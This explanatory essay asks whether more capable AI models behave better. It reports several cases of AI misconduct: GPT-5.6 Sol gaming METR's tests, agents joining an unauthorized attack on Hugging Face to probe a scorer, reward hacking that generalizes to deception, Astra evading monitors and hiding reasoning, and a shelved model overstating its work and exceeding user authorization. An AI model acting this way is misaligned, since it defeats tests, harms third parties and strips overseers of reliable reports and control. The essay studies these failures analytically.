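*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) looks at a larger group and finds that models from different companies can have similar capability scores but different safety scores. In the first 21 models, the correlation between capability and the paper's measure of misalignment had a magnitude of 0.45. Adding 19 newer models reduced this to 0.16, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out 0.45.

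Capability can also change how models misbehave. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) put ten versions of leading models in situations where serving one party's interests meant breaking a rule, and eight of them misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Some of the stronger models tended to choose roundabout methods that hid the violation. But OpenAI's GPT-5 series, also highly capable, did much better than the rest, which again suggests that training matters.

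### How capable is a model that cheats?

Misbehavior can make a model's capability hard to measure. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

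METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. A model cheats, in METR's sense, when it exploits faults in the test or uses forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
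| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

To see why the estimates differ so much, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks of equal length. It solves three, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the attempts with cheating are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of that length are therefore beyond the model's time horizon, exactly at it or well within it, depending only on the scoring rule.

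The choice also affects how Sol compares with other models. Transformer reports that, under METR's usual rule, Sol is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting Sol's cheating as success would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6, if the estimates for those models stayed the same. Someone who wants working software should count cheating as failure, since a program that only appears to pass its tests is of little use.

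METR considers none of the three estimates reliable. It judged from other test results and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. It also notes that prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats, so two models' cheating rates are comparable only if both models had the same prompts.

The evaluation was independent, but OpenAI supplied access and some private information under a confidentiality agreement and reviewed METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that depended on private information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

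### Agents that wanted to understand the scorer

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an unauthorized attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their computer-security skills. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), investigated why and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

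Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had mistakenly been given tasks that they could not pass honestly. They recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment but joined it anyway, so they had not misunderstood what OpenAI wanted. Together they achieved things that none of them could have achieved alone, so in this case greater capability made the result worse.

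The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The main finding is an inference from what the agents under investigation wrote, and a single incident can't show how common such behavior is.

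### When a bad lesson spreads

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models can learn broader misbehavior from reward hacking, such as exploiting a faulty test. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model that reward hacks learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. Once it has learned that satisfying the evaluator is easier than doing the work, it can apply the same strategy to other tasks, and may also come to deceive people or hide its intentions.

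InstructGPT benefited from similar generalization. Most of its training examples were in English, yet it sometimes followed instructions in other languages and could answer questions about code. A model that generalizes well from good examples may also generalize well from bad ones.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It reports how much the other behavior of 13 models worsened after they were trained on insecure code, as in the earlier experiment with GPT-4o. Larger models tended to worsen more, with a correlation of 0.67. The effect came mainly from models with more than 200 billion parameters, while the smallest hardly changed and one with 20 billion parameters improved. The study included few very large models, so the result could depend on how particular ones were built.

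Such training can also damage a model's abilities, which makes the results harder to interpret. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a model might give a false answer because it has forgotten the right one, or agree with a misleading user because it can no longer detect the mistake. Either would count as worse behavior on a test, even if the model's tendencies had not changed. In the paper's experiments, models that lost more capability tended to score worse, but only slightly. Models trained on bad examples also changed more than models given similar training with different content, so lost capability could not explain the whole effect.

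### From Sol to Astra to the model OpenAI shelved

In OpenAI's next releases after Sol, capability and measured behavior first improved together and then diverged. The company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the most intelligent and the best aligned in the world. It reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and says that Astra helped solve long-open problems. A mathematician who wants a proof clearly benefits from this greater capability.

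OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authority and less likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting data or making unauthorized purchases. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehavior. These are all OpenAI's own results.

They don't show that Astra behaves better because it is more capable. OpenAI strengthened its alignment training after the attack on Hugging Face, and also changed the data and grading used to train the model. A less capable model with the same changes might have improved just as much.

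The number of flags can also fall because the monitor catches less. Suppose a model commits 100 unwanted acts and the monitor flags 80. If its successor hides its acts better, the monitor might flag only 40 even though the successor also commits 100. METR raised this concern in its evaluation of Sol. It found Sol's visible misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had managed to detect it, and said it might worry more if future models showed much less.

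OpenAI found that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. It also sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when OpenAI told it to. This doesn't show that Astra hides misbehavior in ordinary use, but it does make the number of flags weaker evidence of how often the model misbehaves for Astra than for Sol.

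Later that month, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays an account in the *Wall Street Journal*. But it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went beyond what users had authorized.

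Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from being lazy when it meets an obstacle. An agent that can't open a file it needs might give up at once, which is useless, or use a colleague's password, which goes too far. Training that rewards finished tasks discourages giving up but may encourage using the password. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy, but Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

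The decision also affects what we can learn from released models. If developers withhold capable models that behave badly, capability and good behavior will seem more closely linked than they are. Someone who compared only Sol and GPT-6 Astra would see improvement and miss the model that came next. This filtering helps users, provided the developer's tests can catch bad models.

### How often a model misbehaves and how much harm it does

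Even a model that really misbehaves less often can do more harm, because the harm also depends on what each act can do. For a given number of tasks,

expected harm = number of tasks × unwanted acts per task × average harm per act.

The table compares two models with made-up figures.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted acts per 1,000 tasks | 2 | 1 |
| Average harm per act | $100 | $1,000 |
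| Expected harm per 1,000 tasks | $200 | $1,000 |

Suppose a new model acts harmfully half as often per task as the old one, but each harmful act does ten times as much harm. The expected harm per task is then five times as high. With the rate halved, the new model is safer only if the harm per act less than doubles. If people also give the new model three times as many tasks because it is more useful, the total expected harm is fifteen times as high.

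The new model could still be worth having. If it adds $2 of value per task, then over 1,000 tasks it adds $2,000 of value and $800 of expected harm. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on who bears the harm.

OpenAI's overview of Astra contains evidence about both the rate of misdirected acts, in the halved number of flags, and the harm such acts could do. Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the level of cybersecurity capability that the company calls Critical. With suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A misdirected act by such a model could do far more damage than one by a weaker model.

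The overview doesn't combine frequency and severity into an estimate of expected harm. Counting only the more serious flags partly accounts for severity, but it treats all acts in that category as equally harmful. Nobody knows whether the harm per act has grown by a factor of two, ten or a hundred, so we can't tell from these figures whether Astra's expected harm is higher or lower than Sol's.

An average is also hard to estimate when most of the harm comes from rare events. Suppose 999 unwanted acts in 1,000 cost $1 each and the remaining one costs $999,001. The average is $1,000, but a developer who examined 100 of these acts at random would have a 90% chance of seeing only the $1 ones.

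Developers can reduce the harm per act without changing the model by limiting its access or stopping it in time. In the example with two models, a monitor that prevented 80% of the new model's harm would bring the expected harm back to the old model's $200. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's work with tools for outside customers, but the company's tests of evasion suggest that monitoring may become less effective as models improve. Researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).
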